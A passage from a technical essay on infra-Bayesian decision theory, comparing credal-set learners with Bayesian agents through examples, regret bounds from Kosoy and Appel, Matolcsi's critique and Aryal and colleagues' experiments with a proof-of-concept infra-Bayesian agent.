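Filan asked why this requires anything new. He suggested that a Bayesian could use a mixture of all the distributions in the set and do well if the truth was in the set and badly if it wasn't. That sounded no worse than the guarantee from using the set itself.

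In reply, Kosoy used the sequence in which every other bit is 0. Suppose the remaining bits follow no pattern the agent can compute. The credal set allows for such bits, but a mixture has to give them definite probabilities, and an agent can only use a mixture it can compute. A Bayesian agent is therefore certain that the world has low computational complexity, which Kosoy called a "dogmatic belief". The belief is false here, and she is not surprised that an agent gets into trouble after giving probability 1 to something false.

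A false belief about the remaining bits need not cause trouble, though. A Bayesian can adopt the hypothesis that every second bit is 0 and the others are fair coin tosses. This hypothesis may be wrong about the others, but it predicts the zeros perfectly.

The difficulty comes from competition with other hypotheses. Suppose that 90% of the remaining bits are 1s, in no order the agent can compute, and that the agent starts with equal weights on two hypotheses:

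| Hypothesis | Probability that a regular bit is 0 | Probability that one of the remaining bits is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rival | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The fair-coin hypothesis gives each pair of bits a probability of 0.5. The rival gives a typical pair about 0.58, because its better predictions of the remaining bits more than make up for its worse predictions of the zeros. After 100 pairs, the odds favour the rival by about two million to one. The agent is then almost certain of the rival, which gives each regular bit a 20% chance of being 1, although the regular bits are always 0. From then on, the agent declines any ticket that costs 0.85 and pays 1 when the next regular bit is 0, and so misses a sure gain of 0.15 every time one is offered.

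An obvious remedy is to add a third hypothesis that combines the strengths of both. Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction, extends this remedy by using a prior over all computable descriptions of the sequence, with more weight on shorter ones. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, cites a theorem that Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011. If every other bit is 0, the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to 0 on those bits approaches 1, whatever the remaining bits are. (The theorem is for a normalized version, in which the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1.) So an ideal Bayesian does not fail in Kosoy's illustration. Matolcsi described the noisy version, where the regular bits are usually but not always 0, as an open question.

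But no real agent can carry out Solomonoff induction, because it isn't computable. A weaker version of Kosoy's answer to Filan seems right for Bayesians that have to compute their predictions: they may fail to learn a simple truth about one part of the world because their hypotheses are also judged on the parts that none of them gets right.

### What conditioning guarantees

If one of the agent's hypotheses is true and has positive prior probability, the agent's Bayesian predictions converge to the true probabilities, by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's "merging of opinions" theorem. According to *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, when the truth is in the hypothesis class, however large, some Bayesian predictor matches any other predictor up to a term that grows only as the logarithm of the number of observations, but the statistician still has to find the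 right prior.

Conditioning also has a guarantee that doesn't need any hypothesis to be true. Let P be a mixture in which hypothesis Pᵢ has weight wᵢ. The mixture's probability for a sequence of observations is a sum that includes wᵢ × Pᵢ(sequence), so it can't be smaller than that term. Taking logarithms gives

−ln P(sequence) ≤ −ln Pᵢ(sequence) + ln(1 / wᵢ).

The left side is the agent's total log loss, which measures how badly it predicted. It exceeds the total log loss of any hypothesis by at most ln(1 / wᵢ), which is about 14 for a hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a million. This holds for every sequence, even one that an adversary chooses.

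The agent that turned down the tickets had this guarantee. It predicted the whole sequence better than the fair-coin hypothesis did, but the total counts every bit equally, and the agent's bets were only about the zeros.

Cosma Shalizi proved in 2009 that, under certain conditions, when every hypothesis is false the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses whose predictions diverge most slowly from the truth. Divergence is measured by the average extra log loss per observation. The theorem allows each observation to depend on earlier ones, but it requires these average losses to converge. They never do for Gelb's coin with doubling runs. They do in the example with the rival hypothesis, and there the posterior concentrates on the rival, as the theorem predicts.

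The posterior can also behave worse than this suggests at realistic sample sizes. In 2017 Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen simulated an agent fitting curves to data. All of its models assumed that every data point was equally noisy, but about half the simulated points had no noise at all. The best curve was among the models, yet the agent put much of its weight on complicated curves that fitted the noise. Several bad curves averaged together can have a lower log loss than the best single curve, so the evidence does not eliminate them. Grünwald and van Ommen recommended a tempered posterior, in which the data count for less:

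new weight ∝ old weight × (probability the hypothesis gave to the data)^η.

Here η is between 0 and 1, and η = 1 is ordinary conditioning. They gave a method for choosing η from the data, which largely fixed the problem in their simulations. Yann McLatchie and colleagues later showed that for well-behaved models η makes almost no difference to predictions with moderately large samples, so tempering probably matters most with small samples or badly behaved models.

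Tempering would not help the agent with the tickets. With η = 1/2, the odds in favour of the rival grow more slowly, but still without limit. A 2016 proposal by Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker would help. It uses any loss that matters for the decision in place of the probability of the data, and multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss). If the agent counts only log loss on the regular bits and sets η to 1, each pair multiplies the odds on the fair-coin hypothesis by 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. After 20 pairs the odds are about 87 to 1, and the agent buys the tickets. But this is no longer Bayesian conditioning, and someone has to know in advance which predictions will matter.

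### The Dutch-booking argument

Gelb also uses a thought experiment, "Dutch-Booking Bayesians", to show that a Bayesian can lose money steadily in a world outside its hypotheses. (A Dutch book is a series of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss.) Bob, a Bayesian, believes that two yes-or-no questions, A and B, each have an independent 1/2 chance of "yes". An agent called Omega asks him one of them. Bob can bet on "yes", bet on "no" or decline, winning $1.10 if he bets correctly and losing $1 if he bets incorrectly. Omega is good at predicting both the true answers and Bob's.

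Bob assumes that what he says has no influence on the truth. Whichever question he hears, he thinks at least one of the two bets has an even chance or better, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents and he bets. Suppose he would say "yes" to both questions. Omega then asks one that he will get wrong, whenever there is one:

| True answer to A | True answer to B | Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|
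| yes | yes | A | wins $1.10 |
| yes | no | B | loses $1 |
| no | yes | A | loses $1 |
| no | no | A | loses $1 |

The four cases are equally likely, so Bob loses 47.5 cents per round on average. If he notices that "yes" tends to be wrong and switches to "no", Omega foresees the switch.

Gelb's other character, Ingrid, instead has a credal set that covers every way Omega's choice of question might depend on the true answers. For any bets she might plan, some distribution in the set makes her lose on average. Declining is worth 0 under every distribution in the set, so she declines.

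The argument works against the Bayesian it describes, but "Dutch book" is a slight exaggeration, because Bob wins a quarter of the time and his loss becomes nearly certain only over many rounds. Bob would not decline under any distribution that treats Omega's choice as independent of his answer. The same difference between a maximin agent without randomness and an agent with any single prior appeared in the example of Sir Percy's tickets.

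But Bob can give some weight to the hypothesis that Omega picks questions he would get wrong. Gelb mentions this option and objects that it gives the world an odd causal structure. In the story, though, Omega does choose the question by predicting Bob's answer, and Bob can suspect this without an exact model of Omega or himself. If the hypothesis has weight w, he expects to gain 0.05(1 − w) − 0.475w from betting, so he declines once w is above about 0.095. If w starts at 1% and he conditions on his wins and losses, it reaches that level after about 20 rounds on average, when he has lost about $10. He keeps betting indefinitely only if his prior gives the hypothesis zero weight.

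Ingrid's refusal doesn't depend on the infra-Bayesian update either. If she instead conditioned each distribution in her set on hearing question A, her probability of "yes" would range from 0 to 1, because Omega might be asking A only when the answer is "yes" or only when it is "no". Either bet could lose her $1, so she would still decline. With a private coin that Omega can't predict, she could expect to gain 5 cents per round by betting at random, as Sir Percy could with his tickets. The thought experiment therefore supports worst-case choice against a predictor, given a prior that ignores the predictor, but it provides little evidence about how an agent should update.

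### What Kosoy and Appel have proved

A better test of the infra-Bayesian view is whether agents can learn credal hypotheses, and how quickly. In her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) answers this for a simple kind of problem. In a multi-armed bandit, the agent repeatedly chooses one of several "arms", as if playing slot machines, and collects a reward each time. In the standard version, each arm has one fixed distribution of rewards. Kosoy's version instead gives each arm a fixed credal set, which the agent doesn't know. On each round, the outcome may come from any distribution in the chosen arm's set, and an adversary may choose that distribution using everything that has happened so far.

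The agent's hypotheses are assignments of credal sets to arms. Its regret under a hypothesis H after N rounds is

N × (highest lower expectation of any arm under H) − (smallest expected total reward that the agent could earn if H is true).

The first term is what an agent that knew H could guarantee itself by always playing the best arm. The infra-Bayesian learner competes only with an agent that knows the credal sets and prepares for the worst, whereas a Bayesian learner competes with one that knows exactly how the rewards are generated.

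One of Kosoy's examples is an algorithm that sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents may prefer the beach one day and the cinema another, unpredictably, but the total number of trips to the two places has a constant expected value. The algorithm has to learn that value, while leaving the split between beach and cinema unspecified. A standard bandit model doesn't fit, because the traffic has no fixed distribution. Methods for adversarial bandits don't fit either, because with infinitely many light settings they require rewards to vary with the setting in some regular way, and residents may react abruptly to a small change in the lights.

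Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps a list of the hypotheses that are consistent with the outcomes so far. It selects the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome lets it shorten the list substantially. Then it removes the hypotheses that don't fit the average and selects again. The algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic within each one. If the selected hypothesis is true, the agent earns at least the guaranteed reward. If the agent earns less, the outcomes are evidence against the hypothesis.

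Kosoy proves that the algorithm's regret over N rounds grows no faster than the square root of N, apart from logarithmic factors. Playing four times as many rounds therefore roughly doubles the bound on total regret and roughly halves the bound on average regret per round. The bound depends on the number of unknown parameters but not on the number of arms, which can be infinite. In some cases the regret grows only as the logarithm of N. This requires that whenever a false but optimistic hypothesis would lead the agent to a worse arm, its predictions for that arm differ from those of the true hypothesis by at least some fixed amount.

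The theorem covers only credal sets defined by equations, such as "expected trips to the beach and the cinema add up to θ". If the agent sees only heads or tails, the theorem covers hypotheses that give an exact chance of heads or leave it completely open, but not one that puts it between 0.4 and 0.6. Credal sets defined by inequalities are much harder to learn. Kosoy gives a family of problems, with credal sets close to those defined by a single inequality, in which regret must grow at least as fast as N^((D − 3)/(D − 1)), where D is the number of dimensions. With 21 dimensions this is N^0.9, so the average shortfall falls very slowly.

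Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to a much wider class of problems, with the same notion of regret. They point out that several credal hypotheses can be true at once. An agent with low regret under all of its hypotheses therefore earns, on average, close to the best guarantee that any true one offers, or more. This solves the problem with the tickets. "Every regular bit is 0" is true, and it guarantees a gain of 0.15 from each ticket, so an agent with low regret under that hypothesis must end up buying nearly all of them. How well a rival hypothesis predicts the other bits makes no difference. (With only two options, buying and not buying, a standard adversarial bandit algorithm would learn this too. The new theory matters more when there are too many options to try each of them.)

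Their main theorem uses a number called the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. Roughly, it measures how much reward the agent must risk losing while it can't yet tell its current forecast apart from the hypotheses that are close to it. If dec(ε) is the coefficient at closeness ε, then the regret after T rounds is at most

2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ,

where α limits how far the agent's forecasts overestimate its rewards in total, and δ is the probability that the limits on its forecasting errors fail. The appropriate ε is √(β / T), where β limits the total inaccuracy of the forecasts. So if dec(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε and β stays small, the first term grows as the square root of T. Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound. It doesn't match the upper one, but it shows that if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below a fixed power of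 T smaller than T itself.

The newer regret bounds improve on earlier ones in two special cases. For a class of bandits like those in Kosoy's thesis, the bound now grows linearly with the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class instead of with its square. For tasks made up of many separate episodes of several steps each, the bound over T episodes grows as T^(1/2), while the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Ignoring other factors, the new bound after a million episodes would be 1,000 and the earlier one 10,000.

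IUCB eliminates hypotheses from a list, while Appel and Kosoy's agent makes its forecasts with something like a prediction market. Neither algorithm uses the infra-Bayesian update. In the market, each hypothesis is a bettor with some wealth, and the algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds stayed far from every distribution a true hypothesis allows, that hypothesis would keep gaining wealth. It can't end up with more than all the wealth, so the total inaccuracy β is bounded. With 1,000 hypotheses and a failure probability of 1%, the bound is about 12, however many rounds the agent plays. Appel and Kosoy note that this is close to what Bayesian updating achieves when hypotheses are single distributions.

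The rule for updating wealth also resembles Bayesian updating. A Bayesian multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the observation, divided by the probability the overall forecast gave. The market takes the square root of this ratio, much like a tempered posterior with η = 1/2, and adds a correction that makes each bet fair at the current odds. When a hypothesis is a credal set, the market uses the distribution in that set closest to the forecast.

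The market has one more bettor, which always bets that rewards will be lower than the forecast. Appel and Kosoy need this bettor because a forecast can agree with a true credal hypothesis and still overestimate rewards. Suppose a hypothesis says only that some arm's average reward is at least 0.7. If the arm's average reward is 0.8 and the agent keeps forecasting 0.9, the hypothesis gives no grounds for betting against the forecast, because 0.9 is also above 0.7.

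None of this depends on off-branch value. In tasks with several steps, the agent chooses a complete policy before each episode starts, so it never has to reconsider its plan partway through, and dynamic consistency doesn't come up. Kosoy has said she isn't sure the update rule was necessary for good guarantees in worlds too complex to compute. She considers a good update rule nice to have, but says good learning algorithms seem more important in practice.

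These results weaken the realizability assumption, but they still require at least one hypothesis whose credal set contains the actual distribution on every round. Although the theory is motivated by agents' limited computing power, neither work offers an efficient algorithm. For the episodic tasks, Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any algorithm that runs in a reasonable time can achieve regret that grows as the square root of T.

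### How much detail a hypothesis needs

Matolcsi doubts that credal hypotheses can be both simple enough to fit in an agent and detailed enough to protect it. He first notes that an agent with low regret under its hypotheses can still behave strangely in environments outside them. Suppose one action is always worse than another, and all of the agent's hypotheses are standard bandits with two possible observations, 0 and 1. The agent could take the worse action for as long as the observations go 0, 1, 0, 1, and after that always take the better one. In any standard bandit the pattern soon breaks, and the agent takes the worse action only about twice on average, so its regret is tiny. But if the observations keep alternating, it takes the worse action forever.

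Credal hypotheses rule out some failures of this kind. Matolcsi considers a world with a "good" observation at every position divisible by a square above 1 (4, 9, 25 and so on) and a different observation at all other positions. An agent might be unable to represent this pattern exactly, but it could represent "every fourth and every ninth observation is good, and the rest could be anything".

For example, suppose that each bad observation causes a loss of 1 and that the square-free positions are the bad ones. Suppose also that the agent has a flaw that makes it lose an extra 0.1 per round through its own actions when it sees this sequence. Under the credal hypothesis, bad observations alone can cause an average loss of at most 2/3 per round, because 2/3 of positions are divisible by neither 4 nor 9. About 61% of numbers are square-free, so bad observations in this sequence cause an average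 loss of about 0.61, and the flaw raises the total to 0.71, which is more than 2/3. The agent's regret under the hypothesis would therefore be substantial, so an agent with low regret can't have this flaw.

If the flaw added a loss of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the total would be about 0.66, just under 2/3, and the hypothesis would no longer rule out the flaw. The guarantee rules out a mistake only if the good luck missing from the hypothesis reduces the agent's loss by less than the mistake increases it. Ruling out smaller mistakes therefore takes a more detailed hypothesis (adding "and every 25th" would be enough here). Matolcsi suspects that the real world would require an infeasible amount of detail, though he still considers the theory some improvement on one that needs a full model.

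Matolcsi illustrates the worry with an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. It expects the worst from everything it has no model of. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket, which together are worth more to it than an unburnt hand. None of its hypotheses allows for so much good luck, so its guarantees no longer apply, and nothing in the theory stops it from touching the stove. Matolcsi considers adding hypotheses such as one in which the stove burns and everything else causes an average loss of at most x, but each would have to specify the period over which the average is taken. A world where runs of good and bad luck keep getting longer, as they do with Gelb's coin, would eventually violate every such hypothesis.

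A reply under the post argued that an agent in this position would touch the stove in order to explore. A natural algorithm, such as one in the IUCB family, would do so only if touching the stove paid off under some plausible hypothesis. With a rich enough prior, the reply continued, an agent can never be certain that touching the stove has no hidden benefit, and people who experimented with chemicals once looked just as foolish. The reply conceded that a regret bound doesn't by itself forbid touching the stove. It considered a stricter requirement that would, but found problems with it.

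According to the same reply, a prior that is both rich and tractable probably exists, because simple deep learning algorithms already do well in many different fields. Their success is some evidence that learners can find useful regularities in the world without modelling all of it. But these algorithms don't use credal sets, so their success is equally encouraging for a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all slightly false.

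## Tests of an infra-Bayesian agent against Bayesian ones

The learning algorithms with proved regret bounds don't use the infra-Bayesian update. In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published a program that does, which they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. They tested it on four problems, three of them alongside Bayesian agents.

### How the program stores a belief

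An infradistribution contains infinitely many a-measures, but in small problems only a few of them ever determine a minimum. The program stores only those few, much as a polygon can be described by listing its corners. For a given plan in the coin game, the list would have two entries, one for COPY and one for REVERSE HEADS. After an observation, the program updates each entry's scale factor and off-branch value, then normalizes the whole list. This operation maps straight lines to straight lines, so it creates no new corners and the list doesn't grow as the agent learns.

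The list of a-measures grows when the agent combines hypotheses. A Knightian mixture joins the hypotheses' lists, while a classical mixture contains an average for every way of picking one entry from each list. For ten hypotheses with two a-measures each, the Knightian mixture has up to 20 entries and the classical mixture has up to 1,024. If each hypothesis has only one a-measure, so does the classical mixture, and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

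Each a-measure also needs a compact description of its probabilities. For one arm of a bandit, the program stores the number of pulls, the number of rewards, and a weighted list of possible reward probabilities. It can reweight the list by Bayes's rule using only the two counts, so the agent still learns in the ordinary way within each a-measure and takes the worst case only across a-measures.

To check their code, Aryal and colleagues gave a Bayesian agent a grid of possible reward probabilities for two arms, and gave the infra-Bayesian agent the same grid inside a single a-measure. With matched random seeds, the two agents had exactly the same regret and made the same choices in four bandits. This agreement is mathematically required, so it is evidence that the code works but doesn't show which theory is better.

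### Two arms with known limits

In the next test, the agent knows only that arm 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism, possibly an adversary, picks new probabilities within these limits before every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, because that guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per pull, while arm 1 guarantees only 0.3. At worst, the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, and the agent averages 0.3 less per pull than someone who knew them. An agent that always pulls arm 1 can average 0.5 less, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8.

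The Bayesian agents in this test each put all their probability on one corner of the allowed region. An agent certain that arm 1 averages 0.7 and arm 2 averages 0.4 pulls arm 1. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would favour arm 2, with an expected reward of 0.6 compared with 0.5 for arm 1. The test shows that a Bayesian can do badly with an arbitrary prior, which few Bayesians would dispute.

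The infra-Bayesian agent keeps pulling arm 2 even if arm 1 gives higher rewards for a thousand rounds. Aryal and colleagues defend this on the grounds that an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward when the agent switches. That defence seems too strong, because an agent can guard against such an adversary and still learn from rewards. According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026), bandits with credal sets reduce to ordinary adversarial bandits when there are finitely many arms, and a standard algorithm called Exp3 solves those. Exp3 picks arms at random, favouring those that have given high rewards. As long as the adversary can't see each random pick in advance, Exp3's average reward approaches at least that of the better fixed arm. It would therefore keep the long-run guarantee of 0.4 and also get more reward if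 arm 1 kept giving 0.7. Exp3 would have been a more informative comparison than a Bayesian with a fixed opinion.

Aryal and colleagues list linear regret among their agent's limitations because the agent keeps losing 0.3 per pull. They measure regret against the best policy for the true environment, whereas Kosoy's bounds measure it against the best guarantee that the true hypothesis offers. That guarantee is 0.4 here, so always pulling arm 2 has no regret by Kosoy's measure. The linear regret therefore doesn't conflict with the square-root bounds, which apply to an agent that still has to learn its credal sets.

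### Newcomb's problem

The third test has no Knightian uncertainty in it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take it together with a transparent box ("two-boxing"). In the version that Aryal and colleagues use, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to one-box and nothing otherwise. If the predictor has accuracy α and the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability

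p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The agent's expected reward is 10 times this probability, plus 1 − p for the transparent box. Raising p from 0 to 1 therefore gains 10(2α − 1) and loses 1, so one-boxing is better whenever α is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing earns $9 on average and two-boxing earns $2. The program correctly one-boxed above 0.55 and two-boxed below it. It also found the best policies in some related games, including ones where the agent has to randomize.

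The program succeeds because it evaluates whole policies and its model of the world includes the predictor's response to them. An agent that follows causal decision theory treats the contents of the box as fixed and always two-boxes. But a Bayesian that evaluated policies with the same formula would one-box at the same accuracies. The program is given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and it has nothing to learn and no set to minimize over. So the result bears on whether agents should choose policies or single acts, not on how they should represent ignorance or update.

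### The trap bandit

Only the last test combines learning with Knightian uncertainty. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, these are the only rewards. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also occasionally gives a reward of −1,000. All the agents start with equal weights on which arm is the 0.7 arm. The Bayesian agents also have a prior probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about that.

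Aryal and colleagues ran two kinds of Bayesian agent. The greedy agent pulls the arm with the higher expected reward. The Thompson sampling agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and pulls the arm that is best under that hypothesis.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 125.8 | 4.5% |
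| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 125.8 | 4.5% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 624 | 960 | 64.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 38.4 | 115.2 | 8% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 580.8 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 5.6 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 7.6 | 1.5% |

The regrets are easier to understand as counts of bad pulls. They are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a trap that goes off on 1% of pulls. The trapped arm would then earn 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average, which is 9.6 less than the other arm. A median regret of 9.6 is therefore one pull of the trapped arm, made while the agent was still learning which arm was which, and a regret of 624 is 65 such pulls. The Bayesian with the 1% prior apparently kept pulling the trapped arm, which otherwise earns more, until the trap went off and proved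 that the world was risky. Such a trap has about a 63% chance of going off within 100 pulls, close to the observed 64.5%.

In a safe world, each pull of the poorer arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent pulled it 99 times out of 100. The agent learned which arm was richer and then avoided it. It never learns that its caution is unnecessary, because the poorer arm behaves the same way in safe and risky worlds.

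Neither arm has a higher expected reward in a risky world than in a safe one, so the worst case always comes from the risky world. The agent therefore acts much as if it were certain of being in a risky world, which is why it matches the Bayesian with the 99% prior so closely. An agent that conditioned the safe and risky hypotheses separately and took the worse of the two would behave the same way. The trap bandit therefore tests worst-case choice, but it gives no reason to prefer the infra-Bayesian update to element-by-element updating.

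A Bayesian also needs much less than a 99% prior on "risky" to be cautious. If w is the probability that the world is risky, the richer arm is worth 0.7 − 10w and the poorer one 0.3, so a greedy Bayesian avoids the richer arm whenever w is above 0.04. Aryal and colleagues tried only 1% and 99%. A Bayesian that gave "safe" and "risky" equal weights to express its ignorance would have avoided the trap about as well as the infra-Bayesian did. It would also have lost about as much in the safe worlds, since roughly 300 harmless pulls of the richer arm would be needed to lower its probability of "risky" from 50% to 4%.

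The infra-Bayesian agent's large advantage is therefore over a Bayesian whose prior is wrong by a factor of 99 in the dangerous direction. That advantage still matters, because designers do sometimes get priors badly wrong, and Aryal and colleagues stress that their agent was cautious without committing to a number. But someone had to choose which worlds went into the Knightian mixture. Suppose the designer added a world in which the poorer arm is the trap. The poorer arm's worst case would then be 0.3 − 10 = −9.7, against −9.3 for the richer one, so an agent that has to settle on one arm would pull the richer arm every time. The maximin rule would then no longer protect the agent from the original trap, however unlikely the new world is.

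Caution is most disadvantageous when nearly all worlds are safe. When 1% of worlds are risky, the Bayesian with the correct prior loses about 600 on average in a risky world, but this adds only about 6 to its average regret over all worlds. The infra-Bayesian agent loses almost 40 in nearly every run, but it had no catastrophes, compared with a rate of 1.5% for the Bayesian agents. This difference in catastrophes is less reliable than the difference in regret. The published rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 runs, and 1.5% would then be only three runs.

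One possible remedy is to make the agent less pessimistic as it learns. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) proposes an agent that keeps an ordinary Bayesian belief and plans for the worst case over a set of models around that belief. The set shrinks as the agent becomes surer which environment it is in. In the paper's worked example, an agent can crawl across a bridge safely or sprint across it, which is quicker but ends in a fall if the environment is hostile. The agent starts to sprint once it is about 98.3% sure that the environment is benign. However, the size of the set cancels out of that comparison, so an expected-value maximizer would switch at the same point. The paper's convergence theorem also assumes that the agent keeps trying actions that tell the environments apart. In the trap bandit, the only such action is pulling the arm that might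 be a trap.

### Larger problems

Aryal and colleagues restrict their program to problems with finitely many outcomes and a small number of hypotheses. It doesn't plan over several steps, although they say some work on this is under way. In each round of the four tests, the agent makes one choice and then sees the result. An experiment would test the update rule itself if it used a problem like the coin game, where an observation comes before the choice, and compared the infra-Bayesian agent with one that updates element by element.

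No later implementation seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest work, Kosoy and Pathak's October 2026 paper, consists of proofs about when a learner can handle credal hypotheses in reasonable computing time. They solve the case where the arms and outcomes are points in two balls, which may have many dimensions. As in Kosoy's thesis, each hypothesis is a set of equations, and an adversary controls whatever the equations leave undetermined.

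The learner keeps a region containing the combinations of arm and average outcome that it currently expects. It picks the arm with the best worst case inside that region. If the outcomes stray too far from the region, it enlarges the region and chooses again. The region starts small, so the learner is at first too optimistic about each arm's worst case, and only bad surprises make it more careful. The number of enlargements grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T.

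In a simpler version, the learner plays each arm for a fixed block of n rounds before checking. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret is at most about n + T/√n. This bound is smallest when n is about T^(2/3), where it is also about T^(2/3). The full version checks after every round, which lowers the bound to √T, and it still runs in polynomial time.

Small changes to the problem make it intractable. If the outcomes range over a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, finding the arm with the best guarantee is NP-hard, even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. The same is true if the arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where choosing the best arm is easy once the agent knows the hypothesis, but learning the hypothesis well enough to choose is computationally hard.
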